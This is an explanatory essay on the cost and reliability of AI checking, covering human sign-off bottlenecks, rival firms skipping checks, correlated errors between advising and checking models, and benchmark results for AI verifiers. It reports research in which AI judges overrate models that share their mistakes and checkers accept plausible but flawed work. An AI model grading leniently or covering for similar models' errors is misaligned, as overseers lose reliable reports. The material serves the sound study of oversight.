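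These checks all cost little compared with a person's time. At the expert wage in GDPval, a 30-minute human check costs about $24, which would buy 29 deep checks. Checking longer tasks costs more. *VeriHarness* (2026) reports $1.44 to $3.92 per task for its AI checks, depending on the model. Computing prices also keep falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices a fifth lower than the previous version's for both reading and writing. A cut like that leaves the cost ratio between writing and checking unchanged but makes both cheaper relative to a person's time.

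### How long a check takes

A cheap check can still be slow, and providers charge more for faster results. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their results and doubles them for a mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster. The same deep check could therefore cost 41 cents with a wait, 82 cents at the standard price, or $1.65 in the faster mode.

Running checks in parallel saves time but not money. Suppose ten separate checks of a memo take 30 minutes in total and the slowest takes six. Running them all at once cuts the delay from 30 minutes to six, but the office still pays for all ten. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that using several checkers greatly reduced the remaining errors, but each additional checker added the cost of another full check.

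Human sign-off has to come after the checks because the person needs their results. If sign-off takes ten minutes, running the ten checks in parallel cuts the total from 40 minutes to 16, making the process 2.5 times as fast. Even instant AI checks could make it only four times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *h* of the original time can't be shortened, the whole process can't become more than 1/*h* times as fast. Lijo's ceiling of about 3.6 for work that an expert reviews has the same cause.

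Waiting for the reviewer can take much longer than the sign-off itself. Suppose memos reach one reviewer at random times and take ten minutes each on average, with some much longer than others. In the standard queueing formula, the average wait before the reviewer starts is

10 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time already taken up. At 80%, a memo waits 40 minutes. At 95%, it waits more than three hours, even though the reviewer can still handle every memo that arrives. Faster AI checks do nothing to shorten this queue unless they reduce the number of memos that need a person or the time each one takes.

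A second reviewer would help, but checking capacity would then grow only as fast as the office hires. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, similarly finds that when checking candidates costs far more than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the checkers can get through.

### When a check pays

A check is worth running if

chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × loss avoided > price of the check + cost of false alarms + cost of delay.

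Suppose 5% of memos are flawed, the deep check catches 70% of the flaws, and acting on a flawed memo costs the office $10,000. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $350 per memo. Running it costs 82 cents per memo. If it flags 20% of sound memos, and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to clear each one, false alarms add about $4.50 per memo. The check is therefore worth running if the delay costs less than about $345 per memo.

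The $350 benefit is right only if someone can fix a flaw for free once the check has found it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) subtract the cost of redoing the work and account for the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. If redoing the memo costs $361, the GDPval figure for an expert's task, and succeeds 75% of the time, the benefit falls to about $250.

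The same reasoning applies to how thorough a check should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule that a deeper check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is less than the extra loss it prevents. If the shallow check catches 40% of flaws, it is worth $200 per memo, and the deep check is worth another $150. The deep check costs only 79 cents more, so the office should choose it unless it causes much more delay or many more false alarms.

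A check may be worth much less to the reviewer than to the company. Suppose a missed flaw costs the company $10,000 but only embarrasses the reviewer, who would pay $200 to avoid the embarrassment. The check is then worth $7 to the reviewer and takes half an hour of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes reviewers of software changes as making this kind of calculation, since a real check takes far more effort than clicking "approve".

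In a model by Huang and colleagues, each worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to AI, and how carefully to check the result. A tiny difference in checking ability can lead one worker to do everything by hand and another to delegate everything. Some workers then deliver worse results for their employer than they did before they had AI, even though they are not lazy, have not misjudged the AI, and have made the best choice for themselves.

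A better advising model can lead to more flawed memos going out. Suppose the delay costs $150 per memo. When 5% of memos are flawed, checking is worth the delay, and 1.5% of all memos go out with a flaw that the check missed. If a new advising model cuts the flaw rate to 2%, the benefit of checking falls to $140 per memo, so the office stops checking and 2% of memos go out flawed. Stopping is sensible if the office bears the whole loss, because it saves more on checking than it loses on the additional flaws, but it is a bad outcome if clients bear most of the loss.

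The office also has to know the flaw rate, which gets harder to measure as flaws become rarer. Finding about ten flawed memos takes an audit of 200 when 5% are flawed, and of 2,000 when 0.5% are. At half an hour per memo, the larger audit takes 1,000 hours. Before deciding to check only the memos an AI model was unsure about, an office would also need to know whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which is even harder to measure. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that if errors become ten times rarer, and the required precision rises in proportion, this measurement takes about a hundred times as many cases with known answers.

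### Rivals who skip the check

Delay may cost very little when a client is happy to wait, but it costs much more when a competitor can answer first. Murray reports that competitive pressure gives some companies a reason to deploy AI systems before people have fully checked them.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $20,000 in profit, and each uses an AI-written memo to prepare its bid. Checking the memo takes a day. If both firms check or both skip checking, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips, it bids a day earlier and its chance rises to 55%, while the other's falls to 45%.

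Whatever the rival does, checking now lowers a firm's chance of winning by five percentage points, a loss worth $1,000. The check still saves only about $345 after subtracting its price and the cost of false alarms, so both firms skip it. Each again has a 50% chance of winning, but both are $345 worse off than if they had both checked. Checking becomes unprofitable once a day's delay lowers the chance of winning by more than about 1.7 percentage points.

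Catalini, Hui and Wu make a similar argument about countries. In their model, governments care about being ahead of their rivals, so a country that pauses to make its AI safer loses ground to one that doesn't.

Liability can change the firms' decision. If each firm had to bear $30,000 of damage from a flawed memo instead of $10,000, the check would prevent $1,050 of expected loss, just enough to cover the delay and the other costs. Firms might also check more if clients could see which advice had been checked and were willing to wait for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose showing clients this through tamper-evident records of how AI produced a piece of work and who approved it.

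A faster check would help too. If the AI check takes 15 minutes and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points, the delay costs $20, and checking pays even when a rival skips it. Human sign-off is harder to justify. Suppose it raises the share of flaws caught from 70% to 90% but takes the rest of the day. It would prevent another $100 of expected loss per memo but cost $980 in lost business.

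Competition can therefore lead firms to keep the AI check and drop the human one, which leaves nobody to catch the mistakes the two models share.

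## Errors that the advising and checking models share

A checking model can miss few errors overall and still miss many of those in the memos it checks. Suppose an advising model accepts 10% of the false claims it encounters, such as an outdated rate of Brazilian import duty, and a checking model accepts 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time. The real rate depends on how much their mistakes overlap, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an exact formula for it.

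### How often both models are wrong

Score each model 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The average scores are the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the average of the scores' product is the rate at which both models accept the claim. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). So

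rate at which both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* now stands for the error correlation, not the false rejection rate. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation | Both accept a false claim | Share of the advising model's mistakes that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |
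| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

Both models can't be wrong more often than the better one is, which is why the rate stops at 5%.

The last column gives the false acceptance rate that an office needs to know. A vendor could truthfully report that its checker accepts only 5% of false claims, while the same checker accepts more than a fifth of the false claims in the office's memos. The vendor tested it on false claims in general, but the only false claims in the memos are ones the advising model has already accepted. A useful test therefore has to use the advising model's own mistakes.

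### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's leaderboard, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

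When the advising model is wrong, a person still gets a warning if the checker reaches a different wrong answer, because the two models disagree, but gets none if both reach the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct where it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

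Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. The remaining agreement was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

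In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

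Two models' errors can become more correlated even as the number they share falls, because better models make fewer errors in total. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both accept a false claim 8.8% of the time, and the checker misses 44% of the advising model's mistakes. If their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept a false claim only 3.1% of the time, but the checker misses 62% of the advising model's mistakes, so checking improves the advice less than before.

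The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the studies are better evidence of a trend than of how similar today's models are. Both studies also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing and which offer only a few wrong answers.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of format by asking models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed on ten of the questions (12.7%). Five AI judges graded the written answers, so their shared errors could have distorted the count. Still, advice is much more like a written answer than a multiple-choice one, so the leaderboards may understate how often models fail together on it.

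### Adding more checkers

Asking more models and taking a vote can't correct an error that all of them make. The accuracy of the vote therefore can't exceed 1 minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

Chen points out that the error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model misses two, and each pair has exactly one missed question in common. All three models might miss the same question, so no vote among them could get it right. Or each pair might miss a different question, so at least one model is right every time. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted.

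Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine judges from seven model families add to one another. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli used their majority answer as ground truth. The average error correlation between judges was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

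effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

However many judges the panel had, the correlation *r* between their errors would keep it from being more accurate than about 1/*r*, or 2.6, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

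All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An office that skips human review whenever its AI checkers agree would miss all of these errors.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors, since people often disagreed about the sentence pairs and the judges may have shared a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. It was worth 2.0 votes on a different task, in which the judges picked the better of two responses and each item had a definite answer. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the original task made their errors more alike.

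### Stacking checks

An office could release a memo only if it passes every check in a series, instead of taking a vote. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when the checks share weaknesses. In one example, half of the answers are wrong before checking. Each check passes every correct answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The table applies Han's results to 1,000 answers.

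| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if errors were independent | Wrong answers left in Han's model | Reliability if independent | Reliability in Han's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 9 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

Reliability here means the share of released answers that are correct. It falls behind the prediction that assumes independent checks because some errors are much easier to catch than others. The first check removes mostly the easy ones, so the errors that reach the second check are disproportionately ones the checker tends to miss. The second check misses 51% of the errors that reach it, and the fifth misses 74%.

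If there are errors that the checker never catches, reliability has a ceiling. Let *f* again be the flawed share before checking, and *b* the share of flawed advice that the checker never catches. Then

highest possible reliability = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* + *fb*).

If half of the answers are wrong and the checker cannot detect a tenth of those, at most 91% of the answers it approves will be correct. In the office where one memo in ten is flawed, a checker that cannot detect the same share of flawed memos would leave about one in every 90 released memos flawed, even after a hundred checks.

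The ceiling assumes that the checks never reject sound advice. When they do, adding checks can eventually lower reliability. In Han's example, each check passes an average of 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to about 62% after 20, because hardly any correct answers pass every check, while a few wrong ones nearly always do. Even at the peak, the checks have rejected about 82% of the correct answers.

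These figures come from a mathematical model and simulated data, not from real checkers. Later checks are less effective than the first whenever some errors are harder to catch than others, and how much less depends on how widely the difficulty varies. Han chose an amount of variation that gives a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

An office could measure this correlation by collecting known mistakes from its advising model and running the checker twice on each. If 30% of the mistakes pass a single check and about 15% pass both, the correlation is roughly 0.3. Finding the ceiling takes many more runs. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per mistake weren't enough to distinguish mistakes the checker never caught from mistakes it caught 3% of the time, but fifty were.

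### Asking a different model

The easiest second opinion to get is from the model that wrote the advice. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested how well models correct themselves by planting the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. On average, 14 models that didn't reason before answering were 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the error was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of those in its own replies. Han cites the 64.5% as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking, but the figure is the relative drop in recovery, and Tsui planted the errors.

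That weakness seems fairly easy to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, and models trained to reason before answering showed little or no gap. But Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as though they came from someone else, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is more worrying for an office, because it suggests that asking the same model to review its memo in a new conversation would leave most of the mistakes in place. Many of them probably come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which a new conversation doesn't fill.

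A checking model that differs from the advising model may know things the adviser doesn't. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models check answers to problems ranging from logic puzzles to general knowledge. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger for answers from the same family, and largest for answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

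This pattern arises partly because strong models make few mistakes that they could catch when checking their own answers, while other families include weak models that make many. The strongest models in the study also tended to check their work while solving a problem, so fewer mistakes remained to be found in a second check. Neither explanation accounts for why stronger checkers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families, so using a checker from a different family probably does help.

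Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, on true and false claims that none of the models had written. To compare families, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, an increase that could easily be chance.

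The formula shows why a lower correlation helped so little. These models made many mistakes, so two of them would often have been wrong together even if their errors were unrelated. Some of the models from other families were also less accurate. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, switching families lowers the joint rate from 2.9% to 2.2% if the new checker is as accurate as the old one. If the new checker accepts 8% of false claims instead of 5%, the joint rate stays at 2.9%.

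Kohli's panel included closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its results also give little reason to expect that using models from different developers will prevent shared errors. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges, which together were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

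Lu and colleagues' experiment is closer to checking advice, because their checkers read answers that other models had written. An office should therefore prefer a checker from another model family to the advising model itself, as long as that checker is about as accurate. But the two models may still make the same mistakes. In the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, both models accepted a false claim between 0.5% and 29% of the time, depending on the pair, so testing the particular pair matters much more than knowing who made the models.

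### Finding shared errors without ground truth

All of these measurements require someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "the contract expires before June" and "the contract does not expire before June", so that exactly one of the two is true. Each model judges the two claims separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a minimum for the rate at which both models accept a false claim.

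Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, so their answers are inconsistent. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and a consistency check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. The consistency floor for shared errors is therefore 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

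When models answered in text, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. The method is least informative about the models an office would prefer to use, because a model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero, however many errors it shares with another. The method also gives no useful upper limit, because without ground truth or further assumptions, nobody can rule out that two consistent models are wrong about everything they agree on.

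The method could still be useful for forecasts. Nobody will know for five years whether entering Brazil raises a company's profits over that time, but if two models accept both "it will" and "it will not", the office learns today that neither verdict is reliable. The two claims must be exact opposites, however. "Enter Brazil" and "enter Mexico" could both be good advice, or both bad, so a model that accepts both has not contradicted itself.

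The models' confidence can also help identify shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with about 10% overall. An office could use such a ranking to decide which approved memos people should read first, though it would need access to the models' internal activity. People would also need to check a random sample of the rest, since the models are highly confident in some shared errors.

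### Better checkers and outside evidence

Making the checker more accurate reduces shared errors even if its remaining mistakes are just as correlated with the advising model's. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, cutting the checker's error rate from 5% to 2% lowers the joint rate from 2.9% to 1.7%. Even if the advising model shared all of the checker's remaining mistakes, the joint rate would be 2%, still below the 2.2% from switching model families.

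Gorbett and colleagues saw this effect in their data. When they read verdicts from probes instead of text, the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. The comparison favours the probes because Gorbett and colleagues had trained them on claims with known answers, while the models answered in text without such training.

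Greater accuracy doesn't help with facts that neither model knows. Zietsman (2026) gave four AI reviewers five short computer programs, each of which broke a specialist rule that was hard to infer from the code. Two reviewers were based on Anthropic's Claude models, one on an OpenAI model and one on a Google model, and each examined every program five times. One program broke a rule about which medical codes may be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it every time. Another swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Only the Google reviewer caught this, and it did so every time. Claude stated the swapped values as the correct rule.

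Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are automatic tests of what a program should do in particular cases, and they caught all five errors. But the specifications had an unfair advantage, because Zietsman had planted the errors and then written tests aimed at them. Five programs are also far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss such errors in ordinary work. The experiment does show that a panel of models from three companies can be unanimously wrong about a rule that anyone could look up.

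An accident in an earlier experiment by Zietsman suggests that AI reviewers can use outside evidence too. The descriptions attached to the programs originally stated the rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test how the reviewer performed without them. An office would instead want to give its checker the rules, contracts and figures behind the advice, just as Lijo's reviewer had company filings to consult.

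Shared errors are a good reason to pay for a deep check, in which the checker also reads the sources, even though it costs almost three times as much as nine shallow checks. If the advising model has the import duty wrong, nine checkers that learned the same outdated figure will all approve it, while one that opens the current tariff schedule can see the mistake.

The models can also share errors because they use the same sources. If both read the same faulty market report, comparing the memo with the report will only confirm the mistake. The checker should therefore look for some evidence beyond the documents that the advising model chose. Even then, it can't find a rule that exists only in an internal policy unless somebody realises that the policy applies and gives it to the checker.

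## Benchmark tests of AI checkers

Offices rarely have verified answers to check their own memos against, so researchers test checkers on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger tests, which used 15 models from 2024 and 2025 and 4,444 problems in mathematics, college subjects and logical reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and a grader with the answer key marked the attempts. The researchers kept eight attempts per problem, four right and four wrong where possible. Every model then checked these attempts without the key, writing out its reasoning and judging each one correct or incorrect.

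Comparing the checker's verdicts with the key gives its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Researchers often combine the two into *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers the checker accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A checker that approves everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss, even if most of the answers are right. In Jain and colleagues' test on feedback to students, such a checker could have scored well because most of the answers were right. An office can't calculate its residual error from balanced accuracy alone, because that error also depends on how many of its memos are flawed.

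Some AI graders see the answer key. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) uses a small model to compare each final answer with the key, and a separate check to assess the reasoning without it. Matching an answer to a key is much easier than checking reasoning without one, so a high score on matching is weak evidence that a model could check a memo.

### What makes a mistake easy to catch

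The checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they passed. Zhou and colleagues noticed that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a checker that got the problem wrong could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections.

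How often checkers accepted wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. The checker Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the other checkers showed the same trend. Weak models tend to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. When a strong model overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution is consistent with that mistake, so the later steps don't reveal it.

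Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking them, except on the hardest problems. In mathematics, balanced accuracy on the hardest problems levelled off at around 65%, however capable the checker was. Replacing a small checker, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o also helped little when the advising model was strong.

Checking improves accuracy most when the advising model is fairly weak. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was only 2.5 points.

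### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

AI researchers call the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them the *generation-verification gap*. People show a similar gap when, as often happens, they can pick a name out of a list but can't recall it unaided. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation, as with 3-SAT, a logic problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and gaps in taste, where a model may prefer better writing than it can produce.

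To study the factual kind, the researchers trained eight small open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested each model repeatedly during training. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a while, recognition was well above chance while recall was close to zero, but recall usually caught up with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall of the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

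The researchers also rewrote the training text to change the answers. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was right, they confirmed both the new one and the old one, because the training text didn't include the fact that the old one was now wrong. Most real updates also omit this. If Brazil changes an import duty, a checking model might give the new rate when asked for it and still approve a memo that uses the old one.

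Larger models showed a similar progression. Davidson and colleagues asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the least documented facts. They could recognise but not recall better documented ones, and could do both for the best documented.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the opposite, that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving problems. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly correct. They checked more accurately when given explicit criteria.

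These findings are compatible because the tests used very different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues swapped one invented name for another, with no argument for the wrong name. A nearly correct solution contains one error amid sound reasoning, and a strong model's mistakes come with a coherent argument. The models' initial accuracy also differed. A model that can't recall a fact has plenty of room to do better at recognising it, while a model that already solves 95% of a set of problems has very little room to do better at checking the answers.

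A checker that solved 90% of the problems itself and compared answers would accept roughly 90% of the right answers and reject most of the wrong ones. So if a model checks much less accurately than it solves, the proposed solution is probably biasing its judgments.

Lu and colleagues found that checking improved accuracy more on logical and mathematical tasks than on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. For example, a checker can recalculate a sum in a memo, but it can't work out last quarter's sales by reasoning.

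### Tests from 2026

Tests on newer models show both kinds of error, depending on the form of the check. *VerifierBench* (October 2026) had 19 models write small programs to inspect what an AI agent had done and decide whether it had completed its task. Depending on the model, the programs passed 4% to 21% of the invalid solutions but rejected 30% to 79% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra came first with a normalised accuracy score of 62.1 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 54.0. The programs did best at checking which software tools an agent had used, accepting 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 40.2% on coding tasks.

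Such programs are limited because someone must specify in advance what a valid solution looks like. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that about seven in ten model-written test suites on one programming benchmark required incorrect behaviour. Depending on the setup, the suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct solutions. Keeping only the suites that accepted some known correct solutions cut this rate to 5% or less, and the remaining suites still rejected 83% to 100% of wrong solutions. However, this filter discards many suites and works only if the office already has some correct solutions.

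Models that check written proofs tend to be too lenient. On *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), the best proof checkers mostly scored between 60 and 65, and their main weakness was accepting plausible but invalid proofs. Some also reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 leading models on proofs with planted errors and found that they still fell short of expert agreement.

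The difference probably arises because a test program fails any result that differs from the one its author expected, while a model reading a proof passes it unless it finds a flaw.

AI checkers can catch more flawed proofs when they must justify each step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several checkers on 21 research-level proofs. Ordinary checkers based on GPT-5.4 and a related coding model repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and also rejected valid ones over trivial points. A strict checker that had to justify each step caught the flaw in all ten invalid proofs, but accepted only eight of the 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because a stated condition technically allowed division by zero later in the proof, a case that specialists assume won't arise. Ten invalid proofs is also a very small sample. A checker that misses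 a quarter of all flawed proofs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a checker that either certifies an answer or leaves it undecided. On 185 difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, it certified 105 answers. Of these, 96 were correct under strict marking, an error rate of 8.6%, though all 105 count as correct under more lenient marking. An office using such a checker would need people to check the other 80 answers.

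### What accuracy costs

Checking uses computing power that could have gone into more attempts at the problem. With enough attempts, a model can skip the checker and take a majority vote, choosing the final answer that comes up most often. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two approaches on the same budget. They measured the cost of a problem as

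cost = *S*(1 + *λV*),

where *S* is the number of attempts, *V* the number of checks per attempt, and *λ* the length of a check relative to an attempt. In their main setup, a check could be twice as long as an attempt. With 32 checks, one attempt then cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, checking took eight times as much computing as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. It took 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where it improved the success rate by up to 30% in relative terms. A checker trained for the job needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computing used by one without that training.

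Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing computing budget between attempts and checks. Extra checks are useless if none of the attempts is right. With ten times the computing, their formula gives about 3.7 times as many attempts and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

Another type of checker uses less computation. It reads each attempt once and returns a score without writing any text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a small scoring model with a much larger reasoning checker on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. The table gives their averages for 32 attempts at one problem, with timings from a single graphics processor.

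| Step | Time | Computing, compared with writing |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 attempts | 24 minutes | 100% |
| Score each attempt | 1.7 seconds | 2% |
| Reason about each attempt twice | 57 minutes | about 310% |

The small model wasn't reliable enough to choose answers alone. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time, and choosing whichever of 32 attempts the small model scored highest raised that to 60.8%. A plain majority vote reached 66.6%, and combining the vote with the model's scores reached 69.1%. The reasoning checker beat this combination only when Montgomery and colleagues allowed more than 22.5 minutes per problem.

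These comparisons favour producing more attempts partly because contest answers are numbers, so a computer can count how many attempts agree. An office can't take a majority vote over 32 strategy memos unless it first reduces them to conclusions such as "enter Brazil" or "stay out", which leaves the reasons out of the vote.

Another approach is to combine many weak checkers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) present Weaver, a system that drew on 33 scoring models and AI judges of very uneven quality. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree, using correct answers for only about 1% of the data. Unlike Davidson and colleagues, the paper uses "gap" to mean the share of problems for which a correct answer is among the attempts but the checker fails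 to select it.

Weaver selected a right answer 87.7% of the time on average from attempts written by Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. OpenAI's more advanced o3-mini answered correctly about as often. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a tiny model to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while using up to 99.97% less computing for the checks. But Weaver's calculation assumes that the checkers make unrelated mistakes. If several share an error, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and a model trained to imitate them will probably learn the same error.

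### Having a right answer and picking it

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separates the two things that must go right:

chance of success = chance that a correct answer exists × chance that it is picked if it exists.

Iyengar used published attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, at 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. With thousands of attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 98% of the problems, but majority voting picked a correct answer for only about 43%.

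Repeated attempts also help less than the average success rate suggests. The model was right on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, even with repeated attempts.

Iyengar then derives what an imperfect checker can achieve. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, and the checker accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *a* of wrong ones. The office uses one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that it uses a right answer approaches

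highest possible success = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

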